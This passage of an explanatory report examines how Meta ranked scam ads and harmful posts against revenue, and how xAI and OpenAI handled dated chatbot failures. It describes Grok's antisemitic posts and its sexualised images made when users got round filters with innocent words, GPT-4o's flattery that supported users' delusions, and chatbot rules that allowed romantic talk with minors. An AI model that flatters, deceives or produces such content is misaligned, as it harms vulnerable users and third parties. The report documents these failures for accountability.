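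Some developers mention harm to people directly. The engineer working on the credit card agent said that its mistakes "could cost the users heavily", though he also cited regulation. One of the developers in China worked on a psychological therapy product. When a user showed signs of distress during testing, the team offered to meet in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The developer called this a duty, because the users were helping to test the system.

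These cases show real concern, but for people the team already deals with. A stronger counterexample is an IBM developer in healthcare who seems to have ranked the loss of people's ability to think and choose for themselves above two security risks. In one survey in the review, people who worked on AI were also more likely than not to put fairness above performance, although that is easy to do in a questionnaire. So developers tend to stay close to product goals, but individuals can depart from them.

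### Regulation as a translator

Regulation can give companies a business reason to consider harm to third parties. A developer with no commercial reason to think about a stranger's data still has to obey privacy law, and a breach threatens the launch like any other fault. Eleven of the IBM developers gave compliance as a reason for ranking a risk higher. In the review by Deng and colleagues, four surveys compared what practitioners care about, and privacy came first in all four. The reviewers connect this with existing privacy laws. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents could give them a business reason to consider other harms too.

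A rule draws attention only to the harms it covers. Ren and colleagues interviewed an expert who had tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled the list. Such a list may serve the government's interests more than the public's, and a chatbot could pass the test while giving dangerous medical advice.

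Enforcement also has to be credible. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company put shareholders first because safety violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The engineer said the company wouldn't be the least compliant but would "aim to be the second least". At a company like that, the priority of a harmful failure depends on how well competitors comply with the rules.

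Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up the committees and paperwork that a regulator expects but doesn't change its products. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. A ticket with separate scores for harm and business cost would provide much of that evidence.

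## Internal documents from content moderation

Internal documents record the reasons staff gave one another at the time, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Many of the documents made public through leaks and lawsuits come from social media companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These companies were ranking harmful posts and advertisements on a huge scale long before chatbots became popular. In 2022 Meta was trying to act against about 100 million pieces of content a day, according to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Even if 99 per cent of those actions had been correct, Meta would have made about a million mistakes a day.

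### The official ranking

Meta's published method comes close to ranking by harm severity. Meta says it chooses which posts its human reviewers see first based on how likely a post is to lead to harm, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar system as an alternative to reviewing reports in the order they arrived. Under that older approach, reviewers often spent too much time on posts that were mild or broke no rule.

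The three factors roughly match the parts of the formula for harm severity, except that Meta considers the chance that a post breaks a rule rather than the chance that it hurts someone. A harmful post that no rule forbids will therefore rank low. A post's severity depends on which rule it seems to break. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had ranked its rules by the harm that breaking them could cause, with hate speech above spam, for example.

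### How the public ranks the same harms

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a University of Colorado Boulder study, is based on interviews with 52 people, who sorted 20 kinds of content by severity. Forty of them were experts in fields such as moderation policy and mental health. Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe, though one expert warned that people underrate emotional harm. Participants also considered how vulnerable the victim was, whether the harm was deliberate and how urgently someone needed to act. They disagreed about whether harm was worse in public or in private.

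In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of content. Each person rated half of the types by saying how much they would fine whoever posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any number.

Financial harm ranked second of nine categories, behind harm to vulnerable groups such as children. It ranked first or second in seven of the eight countries and fourth in Egypt. Spam and other abuse of the platform ranked last. The financial harm category included privacy violations as well as fraud and scams, so its rank doesn't show exactly where scams alone would fall. The researchers chose the categories themselves.

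Choosing their own numbers also let people show how much worse they considered some harms than others. Americans rated images of child exploitation 1.9 times as severe as clickbait on a five-point scale, but almost 15 times as severe when they could choose any number. Suppose a reviewer has time to remove either one such image or ten clickbait posts. A reviewer who added up the five-point ratings would remove the clickbait, but one who added up the freely chosen numbers would remove the image. Staff who rate model failures from low to critical can be misled in the same way if they treat the levels as evenly spaced.

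### Scams as a "low severity" problem

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraud that covered about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the stories, by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, and publish them in full. According to one document, Meta classed scam advertising in 2022 as a "low severity" problem and a bad "user experience", whereas respondents to the 2021 survey had ranked financial harm near the top.

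Meta told staff at the time to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands. The reason in the document was commercial: these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which could reduce engagement and revenue. A ranking by harm might also have put these scams first, because a famous face may fool more people.

The table gives other findings from Reuters, with Meta's replies.

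| What the documents record | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| In 2022, Meta had invested too little in automated scam detection, and layoffs then hindered enforcement | It has since substantially increased the number of staff working on scam ads |
| In 2023, users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% | No direct reply; it says user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months |
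| In 2024, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes | No direct reply |
| Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive"; the true figure was lower, but Meta gave no new one |
| Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and expected penalties of up to $1 billion | It denies having a policy of acting only when regulators force it to |
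| In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in six months | The figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit |

A fall in user reports could mean fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. After hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force, she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports, by her estimate. The account stayed up for over a month. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who trusted her, lost C$40,000 to a cryptocurrency scam run from it, and the fraudsters also took money from at least four of her military colleagues. Meta declined to comment on the case.

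Meta's strike limits, eight for a small account and 500 for a large one, could reflect the same tolerance per ad, because an advertiser that runs 60 times as many ads will collect about 60 times as many flags at the same rate of fraud. But a large fraudulent advertiser also reaches more victims, so if Meta had ranked accounts by total harm, it would have had reason to stop the large ones sooner.

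The $1 billion penalty Meta expected equals about seven weeks of its revenue from the legally riskiest ads. The failure to remove these ads seems to have been profitable, because Meta would have lost more by removing them than it expected to pay in fines.

The pass-through also looks low. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) links that estimate to more than $50 billion in consumer losses. Penalties of $1 billion would be a pass-through of 2 per cent if the $50 billion is Meta's share, or about 6 per cent if it is the total for all US scams. The calculation is very rough because the penalties and losses may cover different periods and other businesses also play a part in many scams. Still, both figures are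 well below the 17 per cent needed to rank the invented voice-clone fraud above the leak.

By 2025 Meta had given scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. One analysis estimated that new rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion by making it liable for users' losses. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Fraud had grown since 2022, which might explain some of the change. But Meta planned to concentrate on countries where it feared regulation soon, which weren't necessarily those where victims were losing the most.

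### What a 95 per cent rule implies

Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at 95 per cent certainty implies a particular weighing of two possible mistakes, banning an honest advertiser and missing a fraudster. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm that banning a fraudster prevents, and *L* the loss from banning an honest advertiser. A ban does more good than harm when

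*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*)

For the threshold to be 0.95, *L* must be 19 times *H*. In other words, the rule treats banning one honest advertiser as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. Other views of the two mistakes give very different thresholds:

| A wrongful ban, compared with a missed fraudster | Ban when the probability of fraud is above |
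|---|---|
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| A quarter as bad | 20% |

If the system rates each of 100 advertisers as 90 per cent likely to be a fraudster, and the ratings are accurate, then 90 of them are committing fraud, but under its rule Meta bans none of the 100.

A high threshold is easier to defend than this suggests. A mistaken ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers through Facebook, so *L* isn't only Meta's loss. *H* may also be smaller than it seems, because a banned fraudster can open another account. (Checking advertisers' identities would make that harder.)

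In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more in its ad auctions, a policy it called "penalty bids". The alternative to a ban was then a higher price rather than doing nothing. If the higher price prevents half of the fraud and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would, a 95 per cent threshold for bans implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times as bad as a missed fraudster, down from 19 times when the alternative was doing nothing. Meta says that scam reports fell in its tests and that ad revenue fell slightly. However, it earned more from each scam ad that still ran.

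The calculation has left out one more cost. A ban loses Meta the advertiser's spending, *R*, whether the advertiser is honest or not. If the company counts that loss, it will ban only when

*p* > (*L* + *R*) ÷ (*L* + *H*)

A company could consider the two mistakes equally bad and still arrive at 95 per cent if it valued the lost revenue at 90 per cent of the harm from a fraudster.

The 0.15 per cent revenue limit is better evidence of Meta's motive than the threshold. According to Reuters, the limit covered revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ads by mistake. A company worried only about honest advertisers would have no reason to limit how much scam revenue it gave up.

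### Remedies that Meta had and did not use

Reuters found that Meta had at least two remedies for scam ads that it dropped or held back.

One Meta team dealt with advertisers in China, who spent over $18 billion with the company in 2024 to reach people in other countries, since China blocks Facebook. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The team brought the share down to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Then, after "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), in the words of one document, Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Meta says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

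In an exchange from May 2025, Meta staff gave a clearer reason for a deferral. They had found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Over three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection through Meta's Chinese partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, a tenth of the total. Meta told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

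The other remedy was to check every advertiser's identity. Staff thought Meta could introduce this in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that doing it worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue because it would have to block some advertisers. Meta decided to adopt universal checks only where the law required them. It says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that advertisers it considers verified now provide 70 per cent of its revenue.

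Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, which was close to an experiment in what a company does when harm to users also costs it money. Regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent, though it had also introduced its own scanning system and a website for reporting fraud. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it.

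A high enough penalty did change Meta's priorities, but only in Taiwan, where scam ads became expensive for the company. Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, where they still made money. One document noted that the revenue had moved to those countries and added, "This would go for harm as well".

In Japan, Meta focused on the scams that regulators were likely to see. Officials there were searching its public ad library for fraud, so staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta replies that ads deleted from the library also disappear from its platforms, so the searches did protect users. But this method removes the most visible scams first, even if others are hurting more people,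 so in the earlier model's terms it reduces embarrassment more reliably than harm.

### Extra review for important accounts

Meta's commercial interests also affected how quickly it removed harmful posts. Under its *cross-check* programme, when an account on a special list posts something that appears to break the rules, the post stays up while other staff review it in up to five stages. The Oversight Board reported in its 2022 opinion on the programme that decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta says that most people who see a post see it while it is new, so a late removal prevents little of the harm.

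Meta's cross-check programme protects some people with good reason, such as journalists in war zones whose posts Meta might remove by mistake. But it also covers "business partners", which the Oversight Board took to include celebrities and major companies. When choosing accounts, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It also said it would rather leave up too many posts from these accounts than remove too many, because of "the perception of censorship". In its summary, the Board concluded that cross-check "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights.

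Meta's best defence for not removing posts from listed accounts immediately is that the first decision was often wrong. Depending on the period, the extra review found that between 30 and 90 per cent of these posts broke no rule. When the figure was 30 per cent, however, seven out of ten posts that Meta had left up did break the rules.

Other users could have benefited just as much from a second review. Meta also used software to select posts for this review, regardless of who had written them, and reviewers found that 70 to 80 per cent of these posts were within the rules. But staff had to review posts from the listed accounts first. If they didn't reach one of the other posts within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision, which was probably wrong. Users who weren't on the list were therefore more likely to lose posts that had broken no rule.

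People who appear in a post can be harmed even if they don't use the platform. The Oversight Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent, and that the video was viewed 56 million times before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

Meta treated advertisements similarly. When its software flagged ads from its main Chinese agencies, the company left them up until a person had checked them. According to one document Reuters saw, this delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

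In its response to the Board, Meta agreed to clear the cross-check backlog and, where possible, to separate accounts that it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review. It refused to label the protected accounts publicly, arguing that labels would make them targets. It said that, because Meta is a business, "economic considerations will inevitably be a factor".

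### Seventeen strikes

More than 1,800 plaintiffs, including parents, school districts and state attorneys general, are suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat over harm to children, according to Independent on Saturday's *Unsealed court documents show Meta turned a blind eye to sex trafficking* (2025). A brief unsealed in November 2025 quotes testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being. She testified that when she joined in 2020, Meta had a "17x" strike policy for accounts that repeatedly engaged in sex trafficking, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta 'Lied to Congress' About Risks on Kids, Refused to Enforce Protections*. Under this policy, Meta suspended an account for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" only at the 17th violation. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, written by critics of the company, says internal documentation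 confirmed this.

Meta disputed the plaintiffs' account and said it now removes accounts as soon as it receives a report of sex trafficking. The old rule also seems to have grouped trafficking with sexual solicitation, though an adult who advertises sexual services isn't necessarily trafficking anyone. Jiang and colleagues found that countries disagreed widely about how severe sexual solicitation is. A lenient limit might have made sense for some of these accounts, but it is hard to justify for traffickers.

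Doubts about the reports' accuracy can't easily explain such a high limit. Even if half of all strikes were mistaken and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all 17 strikes against an account were wrong would be only 1 in 131,072. In practice, mistakes tend to repeat, because software that wrongly flags one advert for a massage business will probably flag the next. But a person could check the account after the second or third strike, which would be far better than waiting for the 17th.

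Courts have since made harm to young users much more expensive for Meta. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

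Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) gives the amount as "up to" $17 billion. The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October, Meta also settled with a teenager during a separate trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

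The Los Angeles verdict was about addictive design, not strike limits, and a settlement doesn't establish what happened. But $17 billion is about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue, so harm to users can cost a company a lot.

The money may have come too late to influence the original decisions. At the 12 per cent discount rate from the earlier example, a manager in 2020 who knew that the company would pay $17 billion in 2026 would have counted it as a cost of about $8.6 billion. A manager who thought there was a one in ten chance of paying would have counted it as less than $0.9 billion, and might have left the job before the company had to pay.

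### How typical the documents are

Meta says the documents Reuters obtained "present a selective view", which is a reasonable objection to any leak. People usually leak documents because they object to what is in them, and lawyers pick exhibits that help their clients. A memo about a harmful failure that staff fixed quickly is unlikely to reach a journalist. However, some of the leaked documents do show managers congratulating staff for reducing scams.

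Meta's internal documents are good evidence that particular thresholds existed and that employees gave particular reasons for them. They don't show how often Meta put revenue first, because nobody outside the company knows how many decisions went the other way. They also omit some of the reasons. For example, Meta planned to announce that it would verify all advertisers, then cancelled the announcement, and Reuters found no explanation beyond a note that leadership had changed its mind.

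Meta may also be worse than its competitors at keeping out scam ads. Its staff concluded in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its business in China found that TikTok was stricter and that Google checked identities thoroughly. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November. A proper comparison isn't possible, because a platform can remove more scams either by looking harder or by having more of them, and no platform publishes how common scams are.

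Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that the rate of rule-breaking among Chinese advertisers was disappointing "because there are ways to make it lower". If other companies were using those methods, judging the industry by Meta's records would exaggerate how far it ranks revenue above harm.

### From posts to AI models

Most AI products have different financial incentives. A fraudster pays Meta for every scam ad, so the harm brings in revenue. A chatbot subscriber pays the same fee whether an answer helps or hurts them, so correcting a harmful answer usually costs the company only the work of fixing it. The closest parallel to scam ads is a chatbot that makes more money the longer people talk to it, such as an AI companion. Meta's rules for its own chatbots once allowed romantic conversations with children. Voice-clone fraud is in between, since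 the fraudster may pay for the tool, but the fee is tiny compared with what the victims lose.

AI companies may also face more legal responsibility than platforms that host users' posts. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it, though the law on producing it is unsettled. If courts hold developers responsible for what their models produce, pass-through should be higher than it was for Meta's scam ads.

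Meta promised to review the most harmful content first, but it had also classed scam advertising as low severity. An AI developer could likewise promise to fix its most harmful failures first and then give a low harm score to any failure that would be expensive to fix. This is another reason to have different people score harm and business cost.

AI companies also have to choose thresholds like Meta's. Suppose a chatbot shows a helpline number only when it is 95 per cent certain that a user is suicidal. By the same formula, that threshold treats showing the number unnecessarily as 19 times as bad as failing to show it to someone who needs it. If an unnecessary number does a hundredth as much harm as a missing one, the chatbot should show it whenever the risk is above about 1 per cent. Ending the conversation would harm users who weren't at risk more than showing them the number, so it would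 need a higher threshold.

A regulator could ask developers for these thresholds and for any limit on how much revenue their safety teams may cost them. The answers would probably show more about a company's priorities than its published severity scale.

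## Dated cases of chatbot failures: what was fixed in days and what took months

Company statements, regulators' findings and news reports show when companies learned of several well-known chatbot failures and when they acted, although no collection of internal documents like Meta's has become public for chatbots. Comparing failures within one company holds its size and culture roughly constant.

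In the table, "unknown" means no reliable date is public. The last column is a judgement, because none of these companies has published an estimate of its losses.

| Failure | Company first knew | Public first knew | First dated remedy | Whom it hurt | What the company stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: "white genocide" replies | Unknown | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May: reversed a changed instruction | Society at large | Reputation |
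| xAI: antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 8 July: removed an instruction | Jewish people, society at large | Reputation, advertisers |
| xAI: sexualised images of real people | 28 December 2025 by its own account; staff had warned earlier | June 2025 or earlier | 8 January 2026: first blocks, and a limit to paying users | Third parties, mostly women and girls | Fines and lawsuits, but also a popular feature |
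| OpenAI: flattering update | 27 April 2025; testers had doubts before launch | Late April 2025 | 27 April: new system prompt; 28 April: rollback | Users | Users' trust |
| OpenAI: users' delusions | First signs in March 2025 | Late April 2025 | September 2025: rerouted some chats; October: updated model | Vulnerable users | Lawsuits, but also heavy use |
| OpenAI: talk of suicide | Unknown | August 2025 or earlier | As above | Vulnerable users | Lawsuits |
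| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | June 2025 | February 2026 | June 2025: ban; after the attack: new rules on telling police | Third parties | Lawsuits, regulation |
| Google: Gemini's images of people | Unknown | February 2024 | February 2024: paused the feature | Few people, mildly | Reputation |
| Google: wrong health advice | Unknown | January 2026 | January 2026: removed some summaries | Users | Trust in its search engine |
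| Meta: romantic talk with minors | When it approved the rules; date unknown | August 2025 or earlier | August 2025: deleted the passages | Users under 18 | Lawsuits, regulation |

These cases can show that something happens, but not how often. Suppose a company fixes 95 of every 100 harmful failures within a week and the other five more slowly. If journalists write about half of the slow repairs but only one in 20 of the quick ones, about a third of the published cases will be slow repairs.

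### Grok's posts and Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, so strangers see its mistakes immediately.

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions behind Grok's replies. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next day xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process and had been reversed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI also promised a team to monitor Grok around the clock, according to SpaceDaily.

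In July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible (quoted in Willison, 2025). One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend the politically correct, and another to keep replies "engaging". xAI removed an instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised that Friday night and blamed "deprecated code" in a recent update.

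Both repairs meant editing a few lines of text, so their speed is weak evidence that xAI considered the posts serious. The July posts went on for 16 hours (Ticong, 2025, *Grok's Meltdown*), even though xAI had promised constant monitoring two months earlier.

Grok's sexualised images took longer to fix. The most detailed dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses. On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added a button that let people use Grok to edit any picture on the site, including pictures of other users. X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, and that X started its crisis procedure that day.

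Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December, but only because a user had prompted it to write one. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that xAI itself said nothing for days. Fortune (2026) found that Grok would still put a woman in a transparent bikini on request on 6 January. xAI introduced its first technical limits on 8 January, 11 days after the apology. It blocked such requests to Grok's public account and stopped people without a paid X subscription from making any images through it. It extended the blocks to Grok's other versions on 14 January, 17 days after the apology.

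The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. It estimated that about 23,000 of these, or 2,100 a day, appeared to show children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number, but even if the estimate is five times too high, each day of delay allowed more than 50,000 images.

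xAI was slow partly because the problem was hard to fix. Users got round the existing filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss", and editing the system prompt would not reliably have stopped them. A filter that blocks undressing but allows ordinary swimwear photographs takes work to build. xAI's new limits seem to have helped. In samples taken by the research group AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from over half around the new year to about 10 per cent by mid-January.

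xAI could have switched off image editing while it built better filters. It cut off non-subscribers on 8 January, and there is no obvious technical reason it couldn't have cut off everyone on 28 December. The delay suggests that fixing the problem was a low priority.

### Charging for the feature

Limiting Grok's image generation to paying users drew as much criticism as the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quotes critics who called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". Holyrood reports that the British prime minister's office said the limit turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

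There is a case for limiting image generation on X to subscribers. Fewer users make fewer images, and subscribers are easier to trace because X has their names and payment details. On the same day, xAI also blocked sexualised requests to the public account for everyone, so it wasn't simply selling access to sexualised images. But X could have checked identities without charging, and people who didn't subscribe could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

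On 14 January X announced wider restrictions on using Grok to undress real people in images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) attributes the change to a global backlash. X promised to block images of real people in revealing clothes only where such images were illegal. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that US users could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. A woman in a country without such a law suffers the same harm, so the restrictions followed the company's legal risk more closely than the harm to people.

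Siddiqui and colleagues also give reasons to suggest that people at the companies knew of the problem before 28 December. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. According to KEYT, The Information reported in November that X staff feared the image tool would spread illegal pictures. The first blocks with a known date came more than six months after the June post.

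The warnings had so little effect partly because X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, a problem similar to the unclear ownership that IBM's developers described. xAI's own AI safety team also had only two or three people for most of 2025. xAI had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk because it assumed its safeguards worked. Its assessment didn't consider how many people might make them at once, the part of harm severity that changed when X put an edit button on every picture.

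xAI also had a commercial motive. Musk had been promoting a new measure of success at the company, the number of seconds users spent talking to Grok. During the scandal, from 1 to 19 January, average daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December. Some of the new users may have come for other reasons, such as a new model Musk was advertising. But if the publicity brought in customers, the failure produced a direct gain, which would partly offset the fines and lawsuits. Musk said that when hostile users made Grok do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

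In March 2026 X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut Grok's violations of its rules on sexual content by about half, but it didn't give the starting number. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying they were already taking all reasonable steps. BC FIPA (2026) quotes the commissioner as saying, "I can't force them to do it." That June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

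### Flattery and delusion at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) candidly describes what staff knew before the launch.

OpenAI's automated tests had gone well. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test before launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague warning. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

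Those figures could hardly have revealed the problem. They included thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the product, all of which can rise when a model flatters users. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thinks weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. A tester who found the model too agreeable therefore had no established way to stop the launch. OpenAI later promised to let such problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

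By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and they changed its system prompt late that night. On Monday they began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users had been complaining publicly that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million, so the company had strong commercial reasons to act. But it also had the old version ready to run, which explains the speed at least as well.

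The rollback undid the extra flattery but couldn't remove the whole problem, because users had started losing touch with reality before the update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing secrets of the universe. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, calls this one of the first signs of trouble.

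In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards suicide. On 2 September OpenAI announced a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It was also starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied its safety rules more consistently. On 27 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI announced an updated default model (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

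In OpenAI's own tests, the update raised the share of answers that followed the company's rules from 27 to 92 per cent on prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI rolled back the flattering update four days after starting to release it, but the October update came about seven months after the first emails. Much of the difference is probably technical. In the slower case, OpenAI had no earlier model known to be free of the problem, and it needed clinicians to say what a good answer looked like. Eight weeks from a public plan to an updated model isn't slow for retraining. The period from March to September is harder to explain. OpenAI may not have understood what the emails meant, and GPT-5-thinking, the model it sent distressed users to, came out only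 in August. OpenAI has not said when it first treated these conversations as a safety failure.

The two failures also differed greatly in the usage figures. Flattery affected nearly everyone. According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI estimated in October that 0.07 per cent of its 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These users may already have been ill, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them, so the estimates don't measure how many people it harmed.

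A small group can still account for most of the harm. Suppose the flattery caused each of 500 million users one cent's worth of annoyance, or $5 million in total. Suppose ChatGPT also made things worse for one in 1,000 of the 560,000 people, and each case did $100,000 of harm, as in the earlier invented example. That harm would total $56 million, making the failure that took months to fix about 11 times as harmful as the one that took days. The true rate is unknown, and if it were one in 10,000, the two failures would be about equally harmful.

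OpenAI had commercial reasons both to increase engagement and to make ChatGPT safer. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another reprint of the New York Times article, describes changes that increased ChatGPT's use but put some users at risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October, and the company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. One worry was that users didn't connect emotionally with the newer GPT-5. OpenAI released the safer model that same month, although it was partly meant to reduce emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A simple preference for engagement over safety doesn't explain that decision, though the company also faced a lawsuit by then.

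### The account OpenAI did not report

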